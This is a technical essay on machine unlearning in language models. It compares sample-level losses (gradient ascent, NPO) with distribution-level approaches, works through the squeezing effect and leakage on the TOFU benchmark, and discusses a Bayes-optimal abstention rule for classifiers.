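# Sample-Level and Distribution-Level Unlearning: Does Removing Question-Answer Pairs Remove the Knowledge Behind Them?

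## What a question-answer pair does and does not specify

Machine unlearning aims to remove chosen knowledge, or the effect of chosen training data, from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The field developed around privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data, and researchers asked how a company could honour such a request after training a model on the data. For large language models, researchers now also use unlearning to target copyrighted text and information that could help someone build a weapon.

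Most unlearning methods for language models start from a list of questions paired with the answers the model should stop giving, then train the model further to lower the probability of those answers. This is sample-level unlearning. Critics object that suppressing one statement of a fact doesn't necessarily remove the fact. The model may still give the fact in other words or in reply to other questions, and the fact may remain in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Some of these critics favour distribution-level unlearning, which constrains the model's whole output distribution (the probabilities of everything it might answer) rather than one answer. How much that helps depends partly on what "distribution" means, and researchers use the word in at least three ways.

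### How a model assigns a probability to an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Write $x$ for the question, $y$ for the answer, $y_{<i}$ for the part of the answer before its $i$-th token, and $z_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<i})$ for the logit of token $v$ in a model with weights $\theta$. The probability of the next token is then

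$$\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) = \frac{e^{z_\theta(y_i \mid x,\, y_{<i})}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_\theta(v \mid x,\, y_{<i})}}$$

If a vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding the same constant to all three logits would leave these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. The probability of a whole answer, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

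An unlearning procedure usually takes two sets of examples. The forget set, $D_f$, holds the pairs that the model should lose, and the retain set, $D_r$, holds pairs that it should keep. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) define success by comparison with a reference model retrained in the same way but without the forget set. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) express the same idea as a minimisation over the output distributions that a method can reach, where the goal is to find the one closest to the reference model's. Training the reference model would solve the problem by definition, but this is usually too expensive for a large model, so cheaper methods are needed.

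### Three loss functions

The simplest of the cheaper methods is gradient ascent. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct answer, and gradient ascent runs that process backwards on the forget set. In the form of a loss, a quantity that training makes as small as possible, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

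where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the pairs. The loss has no lower limit, since the logarithm of a probability falls without end as the probability approaches zero. Zhang and colleagues show in a toy classifier that the gradient keeps roughly the same size even after the model has stopped predicting the target answer, so each step keeps pushing the weights. In their experiments on language models, performance on everything else soon fell to nothing and the models wrote gibberish, a failure that they call catastrophic collapse.

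Gradient difference adds a counterweight, the ordinary training loss on the retain set, with a factor $\lambda$ that sets its strength:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GD}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_r}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

This lowers the probability of the answers in the forget set while holding up the probability of those in the retain set.

Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced, changes the forgetting term itself. They took a method for training models on pairs of better and worse answers and kept only the worse answer:

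$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning, not the retrained reference model, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Each pair has the same gradient as in gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight of $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r$ is the answer's current probability divided by its starting probability. The weight is 1 at the start. With $\beta = 1$, it falls to about 0.18 once the probability has dropped to a tenth of its original value, so NPO has less effect on answers that have already become much less likely. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

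NPO is the more stable method, but all three losses depend on the forget set through $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the listed pairs. None has a term for any other answer to the same question. Because the probabilities sum to one, lowering the probability of the listed answer raises the total probability of the others. The increase tends to go to answers that were already likely (the squeezing effect), and these are often rewordings of the listed one.

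### The TOFU benchmark

Researchers usually test these methods on TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes as the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors from preset attributes such as birthplace, birth year, genre and the parents' professions, and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. Since the authors do not exist, no model can have learned about them beforehand. The experimenter fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs and then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, which means 40, 200 or 400 pairs (1%, 5% or 10% of the data). Training the reference model takes little compute here, because it only requires another round of fine-tuning on the remaining pairs.

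To score forgetting, Maini and colleagues use a quantity that they call the truth ratio. For each question $q$ in the forget set, they take a paraphrase $a_0$ of the correct answer and five false answers, $a_1$ to $a_5$, with similar wording. If an answer $a$ has $n$ tokens, its score is $s(a) = P(a \mid q)^{1/n}$, and the truth ratio is

$$R_{\mathrm{truth}} = \frac{s(a_1) + s(a_2) + s(a_3) + s(a_4) + s(a_5)}{5\, s(a_0)}$$

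The exponent $1/n$ corrects for answer length. For a question about the invented author Carmen Montenegro's genre, the paraphrase rewords the correct answer, historical fiction, and one of the false answers is romance. A low ratio means that the model still favours the correct answer. A statistical test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with the reference model's, and its p-value is the "forget quality" score. A high p-value means that the test does not detect a difference between the two models. On the 1% split, none of the four methods Maini and colleagues tried reached a p-value of 0.05.

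TOFU anticipated part of the critics' complaint. Its score uses a reworded answer, because fine-tuning on one wording may inflate the probability of that wording, but it keeps the question exactly as it was in the forget set. TOFU also warned that an unlearning method might change the model's outputs only around a particular query, creating "a false promise of unlearning".

### What one pair leaves out

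*Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses the TOFU fact that the father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, a fictional Taiwanese author, is a civil engineer. A pair for this fact consists of a question about the father's profession ($x$) and a sentence giving it ($y$). The table shows what the pair omits, with illustrative examples that do not come from the benchmark.

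| What the pair omits | Example | Probability missing from the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Other wordings of the answer | "He designs roads and bridges for a living." | Another answer to $x$ |
| Other wordings of the question | "What does Hsiao Yun-Hwa's dad do for work?" | $y$ as the answer to a reworded $x$ |
| The reversed question | "Which Taiwanese author of leadership books is a civil engineer's child?" | The author's name as an answer |
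| Facts that imply it | "What subject did Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father have to study for his job?" | An answer from which the profession follows |

Training can also change what is in the last column. All these probabilities come from the same weights, so lowering one will usually change others. Learning certainly spreads in this way. The fine-tuned model of Kim and colleagues could name the profession when asked about "the father of a Taiwanese author known for leadership books", a description without the author's name. The loss functions don't determine whether forgetting spreads as far as learning did.

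In an example from Kim and colleagues, a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters produced garbled text in reply to the direct question after unlearning, but still answered "civil engineer" to the indirect one. They chose this single case to illustrate a problem, and the unlearning method disrupts the model's internal representations rather than using one of the three losses above. The example shows that unlearning can leave such a gap, but not how often it does.

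In TOFU, the model must forget everything about a person, so the forget set includes all twenty of that author's question-answer pairs, and a fact that appears in several answers is targeted through each of them. Maini and colleagues left to later work the harder-to-define task of forgetting one fact about a person while keeping the rest. The objection that one pair cannot stand for a fact is strongest for that task, because related facts would stay in the retain set and could help reveal the missing one.

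### The claim, and three meanings of "distribution-level"

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, object in general terms that "a single QA pair cannot capture the full extent of knowledge". They conclude that unlearning should constrain the model's output distribution instead of suppressing target answers, and they cite a result about Bayes-optimal decisions in support. In their view, one should check whether the model still markedly prefers some outputs to others for a given input. They reject lengthening the list of answers to suppress because somebody would have to decide where the list ends, and a badly drawn list harms both the forgetting and the knowledge that the model should keep.

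They argue that the usual losses don't constrain where probability goes after it leaves the listed answer, and that a question-answer pair is too narrow to represent the knowledge. Constraining the output distribution after a prompt addresses the first problem directly, but it addresses the second only if the effect carries over to unlisted prompts.

The training loss that Yang and colleagues propose makes this plain. It uses the free energy, a single number that they compute from all the logits at once:

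$$E_\theta(x, y_{<i}) = -\log \sum_{v} e^{z_\theta(v \mid x,\, y_{<i})}$$

They read a low free energy as a sign that the model has a confident answer available. (The formula here sets their temperature constant to 1.) The part of their loss that handles forgetting is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f} \sum_{i} \Big(\max\big(m_i - E_\theta(x, y_{<i}),\, 0\big)\Big)^2$$

which penalises the model whenever the free energy falls below a threshold $m_i$. The sum over $v$ takes in the entire vocabulary, and in that respect the method goes beyond a target answer. But the average still runs over the pairs in the forget set, and the inner sum runs over positions in the listed answer. A reworded question contributes nothing to the loss, and neither does the point that the model reaches after starting its answer in different words. Yang and colleagues say at the outset that an unlearned model should also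 give low probability to paraphrased versions of the forget set. Their loss leaves that to generalisation, just as gradient ascent does.

This is distribution-level unlearning in the sense of a distribution over answers to one prompt. Another sense concerns the distribution of prompts, that is, all the questions that might bring the knowledge out. Kim and colleagues write their goal in these terms, although they do not use the label. For any query $x$ and any piece of knowledge $k$ on the list, they require

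$$\Pr\big[y \in \mathcal{Y}(k) \mid x\big] \le \varepsilon$$

where $\mathcal{Y}(k)$ is the set of all responses that reveal $k$ and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. The condition covers every row of the table above. It is also very hard to check, since nobody can try every query, and a researcher who measures the average leak over a sample of questions has tested something weaker. A rate of 1% could mean a slight risk on every question or a certain leak on one question in a hundred.

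A system can meet this condition without removing anything from the model. Kim and colleagues' system lets the original model draft a response, looks up related entries in a database of forbidden facts, and has an add-on module rewrite the draft if it contains any of those facts. The original weights don't change, so they still contain the information about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father.

In a third body of work, the distribution is that of the training data. Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, treat an unwanted domain, such as toxic comments, as a probability distribution $p_1$ and the material worth keeping as another, $p_2$. They ask for the smallest set of training examples whose deletion leaves an edited dataset, with distribution $p$, such that

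$$\mathrm{KL}(p_1 \,\|\, p) \ge \alpha \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{KL}(p_2 \,\|\, p) \le \varepsilon$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the second distribution describes data from the first and is zero for a perfect match. The edited data should therefore describe the unwanted domain poorly and the rest well. For bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with the same covariance, Allouah and colleagues derive the exact trade-off. Removal up to $\alpha = \mathrm{KL}(p_1 \| p_2)$ does no damage, since $p$ can equal $p_2$. Beyond that point, the smallest possible damage is $\varepsilon = (\sqrt{\alpha} - \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p_1 \| p_2)})^2$. For instance, if the divergence between the two domains is 1, raising the edited data's divergence from the unwanted domain to 4 makes its divergence from the wanted domain at least 1.

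Pandey and Kulkarni (2026), in *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions*, replace the divergence with a hypothesis test. The edited data must be easy for a statistician to distinguish from the unwanted domain and hard to distinguish from the wanted one. This condition implies the earlier one. The vocabulary has become confusing, since Pandey and Kulkarni use "sample-level unlearning" to mean approximating a retrained model after someone has specified which records to delete. Their own work is about choosing those records, not about the wording of answers, so a finding that favours distribution-level unlearning in their sense, or in that of Allouah and colleagues, is not evidence for Yang and colleagues' claim.

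### Removing data and removing knowledge

The retrained reference model is a standard for removing the influence of data, which is a different goal from removing knowledge and can require the opposite result. Suppose a newspaper asks a developer to remove an article that mentions that a politician trained as a civil engineer, and ten other articles in the training data mention it too. A model retrained without that article should still answer correctly when asked what the politician trained as, because the newspaper asked only for its article to be removed. If the politician had asked the developer to remove the fact itself, the same answer would be a failure.

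Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that removing the effects of training data and suppressing outputs are separate goals, and that achieving one does not guarantee the other. For example, a developer can delete every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from a dataset and train a new model, and the new model may still produce pictures that resemble him. Retraining removes only what a person can find in the data and take out beforehand. It does not target what they call latent information, the patterns that a model puts together from many examples.

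Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) found experimental support for this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained language models from scratch and collected 50-token passages that a model could complete word for word from the first 25 tokens. They then deleted those passages from the training data and trained again from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the passages. With a stricter filter, which also deleted text that partly overlapped with a passage, the figure fell to about 1%. Most of the remaining completions therefore seem to have come from near-copies and shared fragments that the exact filter had missed, though some were simple patterns, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen them. The experiment used strings of text rather than facts, and the models were small, with at most 2.8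 billion parameters. Still, a fact has many more possible wordings than a passage has near-copies, so I expect an exact filter to do worse on facts.

The two goals also differ when the deleted data was the only source of a fact. Asked about the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, a reference model with no training data about Hsiao will probably guess, giving more probability to common professions than to rare ones, and some to civil engineering. Matching the reference model means reproducing those guesses. Yang and colleagues aim instead for a model with no marked preference among outputs, which then declines to answer. A model could therefore fully satisfy either their goal or TOFU's statistical test and fail the other.

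The right goal depends on who needs the unlearning. Ren and colleagues suggest that data protection law may require strong guarantees of removal, while a developer who wants to keep hazardous information from users may only need to control the model's outputs. They class gradient ascent and NPO as methods intended to achieve removal, but add that a growing body of research casts doubt on whether they do.

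TOFU's design hides much of this difference. Its facts exist only in the fine-tuning pairs, so a model that never saw an author's twenty pairs has no other source for facts about that author. Real training data is seldom so easy to separate. Yang and colleagues point out that a reference model is often unavailable in practice because nobody can guarantee that the data to forget is cleanly and completely separated from the data to keep.

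## Why suppressing one answer raises the probability of others

The three losses have no term for unlisted answers, but minimising the losses still changes the probabilities of those answers. TOFU includes an invented author, Takashi Nakamura, whose father was a mechanic and whose mother was a florist. Suppose a model is asked what the father did for a living, and it gives "mechanic" a probability of 0.70, "car repairer" 0.15, "garage owner" 0.05, "florist" 0.05 and everything else 0.05. These numbers are made up, and each answer is treated as a single token for simplicity. "Mechanic", "car repairer" and "garage owner" all more or less reveal the fact, and their combined probability is 0.90.

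Now suppose that unlearning cuts the probability of "mechanic" to 0.01 and leaves the other answers in the same proportions. Their combined probability rises from 0.30 to 0.99, so each becomes 3.3 times as likely. "Car repairer" rises to 0.495, and the remaining three rise to 0.165 each. The target answer is 70 times less likely, but the probability of a revealing answer has only fallen from 0.90 to 0.67. Cutting "mechanic" to zero would hardly help, because "car repairer" and "garage owner" would still have a combined probability of two-thirds.

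### One step of gradient ascent

The other answers would keep their proportions if training changed only the logit of "mechanic". Gradient ascent changes the other logits too. For a single token position, write $t$ for the target token and $\pi_v$ for the current probability of token $v$. The loss is

$$\log \pi_t = z_t - \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$$

Its derivative is $1 - \pi_t$ with respect to the target's logit and $-\pi_v$ with respect to any other logit. Training reduces the loss by moving each logit in the opposite direction to its derivative, so a step of size $\eta$ gives

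$$\Delta z_t = -\eta\,(1-\pi_t), \qquad \Delta z_v = +\eta\,\pi_v \quad (v \neq t)$$

The target token's score falls, and every other token's score rises in proportion to its current probability. The most likely alternatives therefore gain the most.

*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang et al., 2025) applies this kind of analysis to unlearning, but it prints the derivatives for gradient ascent with the signs for ordinary training. Taken literally, its formula would make the target answer more likely. This looks like a notation error rather than a flaw in the argument, because the derivation above starts from the paper's own loss for gradient ascent and its result matches the paper's description in words.

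With $\eta = 1$, the first step lowers the logit of "mechanic" by 0.30, raises that of "car repairer" by 0.15, and raises each of the others by 0.05. The table compares the result of six such steps with the simple rescaling.

| Answer | Start | "Mechanic" cut, others rescaled | Six steps of gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | 0.700 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Car repairer | 0.150 | 0.495 | 0.871 |
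| Garage owner | 0.050 | 0.165 | 0.040 |
| Florist | 0.050 | 0.165 | 0.040 |
| Other | 0.050 | 0.165 | 0.040 |
| Total for revealing answers | 0.900 | 0.670 | 0.920 |

"Car repairer" starts three times as likely as "florist" and ends more than twenty times as likely. The total probability of the revealing answers falls to 0.82 about halfway through, then rises to 0.92, slightly above its starting value. In this example, gradient ascent almost eliminates the target answer but makes the model more likely to reveal the fact.

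"Garage owner" and "florist" don't gain in the end, even though their logits rise at every step. For a small step, the log-probability of a non-target answer changes by about

$$\eta\,\Big(\pi_v + \pi_t - \sum_u \pi_u^2\Big)$$

At the start, $\pi_t$ is 0.70 and the sum of squares is 0.52, so every alternative becomes more likely. By the last step, $\pi_t$ has fallen to 0.04 and the sum of squares has risen to 0.58. Only "car repairer" is likely enough to keep gaining, and the rest lose probability to it. Lowering the target's probability always raises the total probability of the other answers, but some of them can still become less likely.

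Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this the squeezing effect. They proved that, in a simple classifier where only the final layer learns, a step of gradient ascent always lowers the target's probability and raises that of whichever other option was most likely beforehand. The effect is stronger when one alternative dominates and when the target is already unlikely. Unlearning usually starts with the target as the model's most likely answer, but the target becomes unlikely as unlearning succeeds, which strengthens the effect.

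NPO pushes less hard at that stage, because its weight shrinks as the target becomes less likely. Ren and Sutherland suggest that limiting the strength of the push is one reason some training methods suffer less from squeezing. But the weight multiplies the whole gradient, so in this example NPO would move the probabilities along roughly the same path as gradient ascent, only more slowly. It could stop earlier on that path, but it would not redirect the probability to different answers.

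### What happens at other prompts

So far, the calculation covers one question. Ren and Sutherland's more general result describes how a training step on one question, $x_u$, with answer $y_u$, changes the model's predictions for another, $x_o$:

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\; A(x_o)\; K(x_o, x_u)\; G(x_u, y_u)$$

The rightmost factor, $G$, is the residual, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits at the training question. For gradient ascent, it contains the terms $1-\pi_t$ and $-\pi_v$ derived above. $K$ measures the similarity between the two examples by comparing how their logits respond to small changes in the weights. It is large when an adjustment made for one question also moves the logits for the other. $A$ is the softmax term, which converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities and keeps the probabilities summing to one.

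Ren and Sutherland illustrate the similarity term with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Training it on an image of a 4 raises the probability of the label "4" for other images of 4s and for some images of 9s, which look similar. It has little effect on images that look different.

The formula predicts that suppression will spread to a reworded question to the extent that the model's weights process the two questions alike. Suppose a reworded question about Nakamura's father starts with the same probabilities as the original, and its logits move half as far. After the six steps in the table, "mechanic" would have a probability of 0.14 on the reworded question, and "car repairer" 0.63. If the logits moved only a tenth as far, "mechanic" would still have a probability of 0.58. The formula therefore predicts that the knowledge will leak through the model's favoured alternatives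 on prompts it processes much like the listed one, and through the target answer itself on prompts it processes differently.

Similarity here is a property of the model's weights, so two questions with the same meaning need not have a high value of $K$. Ren and Sutherland's fine-tuning experiments give some reason to doubt that they do. They asked ChatGPT to rephrase answers from the training data, sometimes keeping the format and sometimes only the meaning, and the models usually assigned higher probability to the versions that kept the format. They cautiously suggest that fine-tuning may be more sensitive to format than to meaning. If the same is true of questions, unlearning a question about one author could affect a question in the same format about another author more than a freely reworded question about the first. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments varied the answers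 rather than the questions.

The result also describes only one small step and ignores terms of order $\eta^2$. Extending it to many steps requires assuming that the similarities between examples stay fairly stable during training. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), a paper on models that handle both images and text, notes that $K$ stays almost fixed in sufficiently wide networks trained with small learning rates. For language models, it credits Ren and Sutherland with validating a weaker condition, in which the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable. Even this weaker condition may well fail when gradient ascent wrecks the model, as in the catastrophic collapse that Zhang and colleagues observed.

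Each pair in the retain set also adds a term to the sum, with the sign of ordinary training, and these terms can cancel part of the suppression at a similar prompt. In TOFU, the retained questions about other authors have much the same form as the questions in the forget set, so the retain and forget terms will often act on the same weights.

### Probability has to move, but not to paraphrases

The squeezing effect does not depend on what the answers mean. If we swap two starting probabilities in the example, so that "florist" starts at 0.15 and "car repairer" at 0.05, the same six steps raise "florist" to 0.87, and the total for the revealing answers falls from 0.80 to 0.09. Gradient ascent works well in this case because the model's second choice happened to be wrong, although the model now gives the father his wife's job. Whether squeezing preserves a fact depends on how the model ranked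 its answers before unlearning.

A model retrained without Nakamura's data would also give "mechanic" a lower probability and other answers a higher one, so any successful unlearning method must do the same. This shift is a problem only if the answers that gain probability still reveal the fact.

Yang and colleagues call this redistribution arbitrary. It is arbitrary in that the person running the procedure doesn't choose where the probability goes, but the direction of each small step is predictable at the listed prompt.

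Sometimes the probability moves to unrelated text instead of a paraphrase. Li and colleagues applied gradient ascent to a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and asked for the professions of Nakamura's parents. The model just repeated the word "always". An 8-billion-parameter model did the same even when asked which city contains the Acropolis. These replies scored zero, the best possible value, on all three of their forgetting measures, although the larger model had lost general knowledge along with its knowledge of the author.

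Ren and Sutherland's own experiments also suggest that probability need not flow to rewordings. They studied NPO's parent method, direct preference optimization (DPO), which is meant to raise the probability of a preferred answer and lower that of a rejected one. They trained models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 example conversations and tracked several kinds of reply to 500 of the prompts. Rephrasings of the rejected answers became less likely, though more slowly than the rejected answers themselves. Almost every reply they tracked became less likely, including the preferred one.

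To find out where the probability had gone, the researchers took the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred answer. The average log-probability of the resulting strings rose from -113 to -63 over eight rounds of training, faster than that of the preferred answers had risen during ordinary fine-tuning. These strings were made of tokens the model already favoured, and were not necessarily good answers.

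Two effects explain how the probabilities of the rephrasings change. Squeezing raises a rephrasing's probability if it is already among the model's most likely answers, while the similarity term lowers it because the rephrasing resembles the answer that training suppresses. In the DPO experiments, the rephrasings were not among the most likely answers, so both effects lowered their probability. In a model that has memorised a fact about an author, a short rewording of that fact may be the most likely answer, and squeezing could then outweigh the similarity term. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a later account of the same theory, lists machine unlearning among the settings where negative gradients occur, but the DPO results don't establish how rephrasings behave in that setting.

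Fine-tuning itself affects the ranking. When Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned models on correct answers alone, rephrasings of those answers became slightly more likely at first and then less likely, while answers to other questions in the training set kept rising in probability. TOFU also begins with fine-tuning on thousands of pairs, so a model's most likely alternatives may include another author's details as well as rewordings of the right answer. One has to measure whether rewordings rank highest.

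### The likelihood-band experiment

Li and colleagues tried to measure it on TOFU, using the split that removes 20 of the 200 authors. They used beam search, which extends several of the most promising partial answers at once, to collect varied replies to the forget-set questions from the model before unlearning. They then sorted the replies by probability into a high band (the top 20%), a middle band (the next 40%) and a low band (the remaining 40%). A language model scored how close each reply was in meaning to the original answer.

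The replies in the high band were the closest in meaning to the listed answer, a link between probability and meaning that the theory doesn't provide. If the most likely alternatives gain the most probability and also tend to repeat the fact, suppressing the listed answer should lead the model to reword it. Li and colleagues attribute the overlap in meaning to what the model learned about language in pre-training.

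They next tracked the log-probabilities of the three bands during unlearning. Under both gradient ascent and NPO, replies in the high band became more likely at first, as the squeezing effect predicts. This pattern faded under gradient ascent as the model broke down, but lasted under NPO. NPO's stability makes it usable but also leaves the favoured rewordings intact for longer.

In the last part of the experiment, the NPO model's replies were much closer to the original answers than those of a model retrained without the 20 authors. Their average similarity was just below that of the high band and above that of the middle band. This is the most important of the three comparisons because the retrained model can only guess, so a higher score means that the NPO model still has some information about the authors.

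The experiment gives good evidence of leakage and weaker evidence about its cause. Beam search returns a small sample of the possible replies, and a rise in their log-probability doesn't show that they received most of the probability that the target answer lost. A reply that was a thousand times less likely than the target could become ten times likelier and still have only a hundredth of the target's original probability. The surplus similarity could also have a simpler explanation than squeezing. NPO may have left the model's knowledge of the fact intact, so the model could still express it in new words.

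The judge also adds some uncertainty, because the prompt Li and colleagues published describes the task as assessing unlearning but says a score of 5 means both success and "identical meaning", which is a failure in unlearning. The ordering of the bands is plausible and fits the theory, but small differences between scores deserve little weight.

Li and colleagues concluded that unlearning should also suppress the answers to which the model assigns high probability.

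### "She mainly writes in English"

Their best-known example of a leak is about the Taiwanese author Hsiao Yun-Hwa. The question is which language she typically writes her books in, and the listed answer is that she writes in English to reach a broad, global audience. After NPO, the 1-billion-parameter model replied, "She mainly writes in English."

| Score | Before unlearning | After NPO |
|---|---|---|
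| Probability of the listed answer | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Truth ratio (inverted, so lower means more forgetting) | 0.63 | 0.34 |

Judging by all three scores, the model seems to have forgotten a lot, but its reply still contains the fact. ROUGE-L measures how much of the listed answer's wording recurs in the same order in the reply. Only "writes", "in" and "English" recur, or three words out of fifteen if the hyphenated name counts as two. The score counts "English" and "in" equally, so a model can score well by dropping the author's name and her reasons for choosing the language.

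The example also shows how a loss over tokens can miss a rewording. The listed answer opens with the author's name, and NPO lowered the probability of that opening, but the reply opens with "She". The reply's sentence does not appear in the forget set, and the loss lowered the probability of "English" only after the words of the listed answer. Any suppression of "English" after "She mainly writes in" would have had to spread there through the similarity term.

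However, this reply is weak evidence that the model still has the knowledge. A model trained without any data about Hsiao might answer English because the question is in English, or Chinese because of her name. If a retrained model would say "English" half the time and a model with the knowledge would always say it, the reply only doubles the odds that the knowledge remains. Li and colleagues also used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, so the reply would be the same whether "English" had a probability of 0.55 or 0.99 at that point. Repeated sampling could distinguish these cases, but it would still need a retrained model for comparison. If an unlearned model never said "English", the unlearning might even have suppressed the answer too much, since a model that had never seen the data would sometimes guess it.

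Several of the other leaks they list from the 8-billion-parameter model have a similar problem. In one, the model says that Wei-Jun Chen grew up in Taipei and that this influenced his writing on sustainability, but the question had already mentioned both his childhood there and his work on sustainability. In another, the model says that a book called *Modern Diets and Global Health* is about modern diets and health.

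One case is much harder to explain as a guess. Asked for a book by Xin Lee Williams with a theme like that of "The Town That Drowned", the model answered "The Village That Vanished", the exact title in the forget set. A retrained model might well invent a title with the same pattern, but it would very rarely produce this exact one. The model scored 0.17 on probability for the listed answer and 0.36 on ROUGE-L, both higher than in the English example but far below a memorised answer's scores.

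## Does Bayesian optimality favour constraining the whole distribution?

To prevent leaks like these, Yang and colleagues want to constrain the whole output distribution. They write that when the goal is to control implicit knowledge, "optimal behavior arises from constraining the model's output distribution", and they credit this idea to research on Bayesian optimality. A decision rule is Bayes-optimal if no other rule has a lower expected loss, given the true probabilities. A proof that distribution-level unlearning is Bayes-optimal would strongly support their approach, because it would hold for any model and any benchmark.

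Yang and colleagues' source is *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023), which studies image classifiers that can decline to answer. The preprint doesn't discuss unlearning, so any support it gives Yang and colleagues depends on applying its results to a different problem.

### When a classifier should decline to answer

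A classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs might decline to label a photograph because it is too blurred to tell which animal it shows, or because it shows something else, such as an aeroplane. Narasimhan and colleagues look for one rule that handles both cases. They write $P_{\mathrm{in}}(x)$ for the probability of input $x$ in familiar data (data like the training set), $P_{\mathrm{out}}(x)$ for its probability in unfamiliar data, and $P_{\mathrm{in}}(y \mid x)$ for the probability of label $y$ when the input is familiar. The loss is $c_{\mathrm{in}}$ for refusing a familiar input, $c_{\mathrm{out}}$ for answering an unfamiliar one, and $1 - c_{\mathrm{in}} - c_{\mathrm{out}}$ for answering a familiar one wrongly.

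The best rule compares two expected costs for each input. Refusing costs $c_{\mathrm{in}} P_{\mathrm{in}}(x)$. Answering with the most probable label costs

$$(1 - c_{\mathrm{in}} - c_{\mathrm{out}})\, P_{\mathrm{in}}(x) \big(1 - \max_y P_{\mathrm{in}}(y \mid x)\big) + c_{\mathrm{out}}\, P_{\mathrm{out}}(x)$$

Dividing both by $P_{\mathrm{in}}(x)$ gives their Lemma 3.1, by which the classifier should refuse exactly when

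$$(1 - c_{\mathrm{in}} - c_{\mathrm{out}}) \big(1 - \max_y P_{\mathrm{in}}(y \mid x)\big) + c_{\mathrm{out}}\, \frac{P_{\mathrm{out}}(x)}{P_{\mathrm{in}}(x)} > c_{\mathrm{in}}$$

The first term deals with the blurred photograph and the second with the aeroplane. The fraction in the second term is the density ratio, which is high for inputs that are more common in unfamiliar than in familiar data. The table shows the rule applied with $c_{\mathrm{in}} = 0.2$ and $c_{\mathrm{out}} = 0.3$.

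| Probability of the top label | Density ratio | Left-hand side | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.055 | Answer |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.325 | Refuse |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 | Refuse |

The top label has the same probability in the first two rows, but the decisions differ. At that probability, the classifier should start refusing when the density ratio passes about 0.58.

Two older rules are special cases. If answering unfamiliar inputs carries no penalty ($c_{\mathrm{out}} = 0$), the decision to refuse depends only on confidence, and with $c_{\mathrm{in}} = 0.2$ the classifier should refuse whenever its top probability is below 0.75. If $c_{\mathrm{in}} + c_{\mathrm{out}} = 1$, wrong labels carry no penalty and the decision depends only on the density ratio.

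### Why confidence alone can mislead

Many systems refuse when the top probability falls below a fixed threshold, whatever the input. Narasimhan and colleagues show how this can go wrong when the test data includes a class, $L$, that was missing from the training data. In this setting, the best rule is to refuse when the true probability of the unseen class, $P_{\mathrm{te}}(L \mid x)$, exceeds a threshold $t^*$, which depends on the costs and on how common the class is. But the classifier has no label for the unseen class, so it divides all its probability among the classes it knows:

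$$P_{\mathrm{in}}(y \mid x) = \frac{P_{\mathrm{te}}(y \mid x)}{1 - P_{\mathrm{te}}(L \mid x)}$$

The division inflates the classifier's confidence most when the unseen class is most likely. Suppose one photograph has a 90% probability of showing an aeroplane, 9% a cat and 1% a dog. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs will give "cat" a probability of 90%. A second photograph has a 60% probability of showing a cat and 40% a dog. With a threshold of 75%, the classifier will answer the first and refuse the second, and both decisions are wrong if $t^*$ is 0.5.

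Lemma 3.2 restates the best rule in terms of the classifier's own confidence and reverses the inequality. The classifier should refuse when its top probability is *above* a threshold. Because that threshold varies from input to input, the lemma doesn't mean that high confidence is generally a bad sign.

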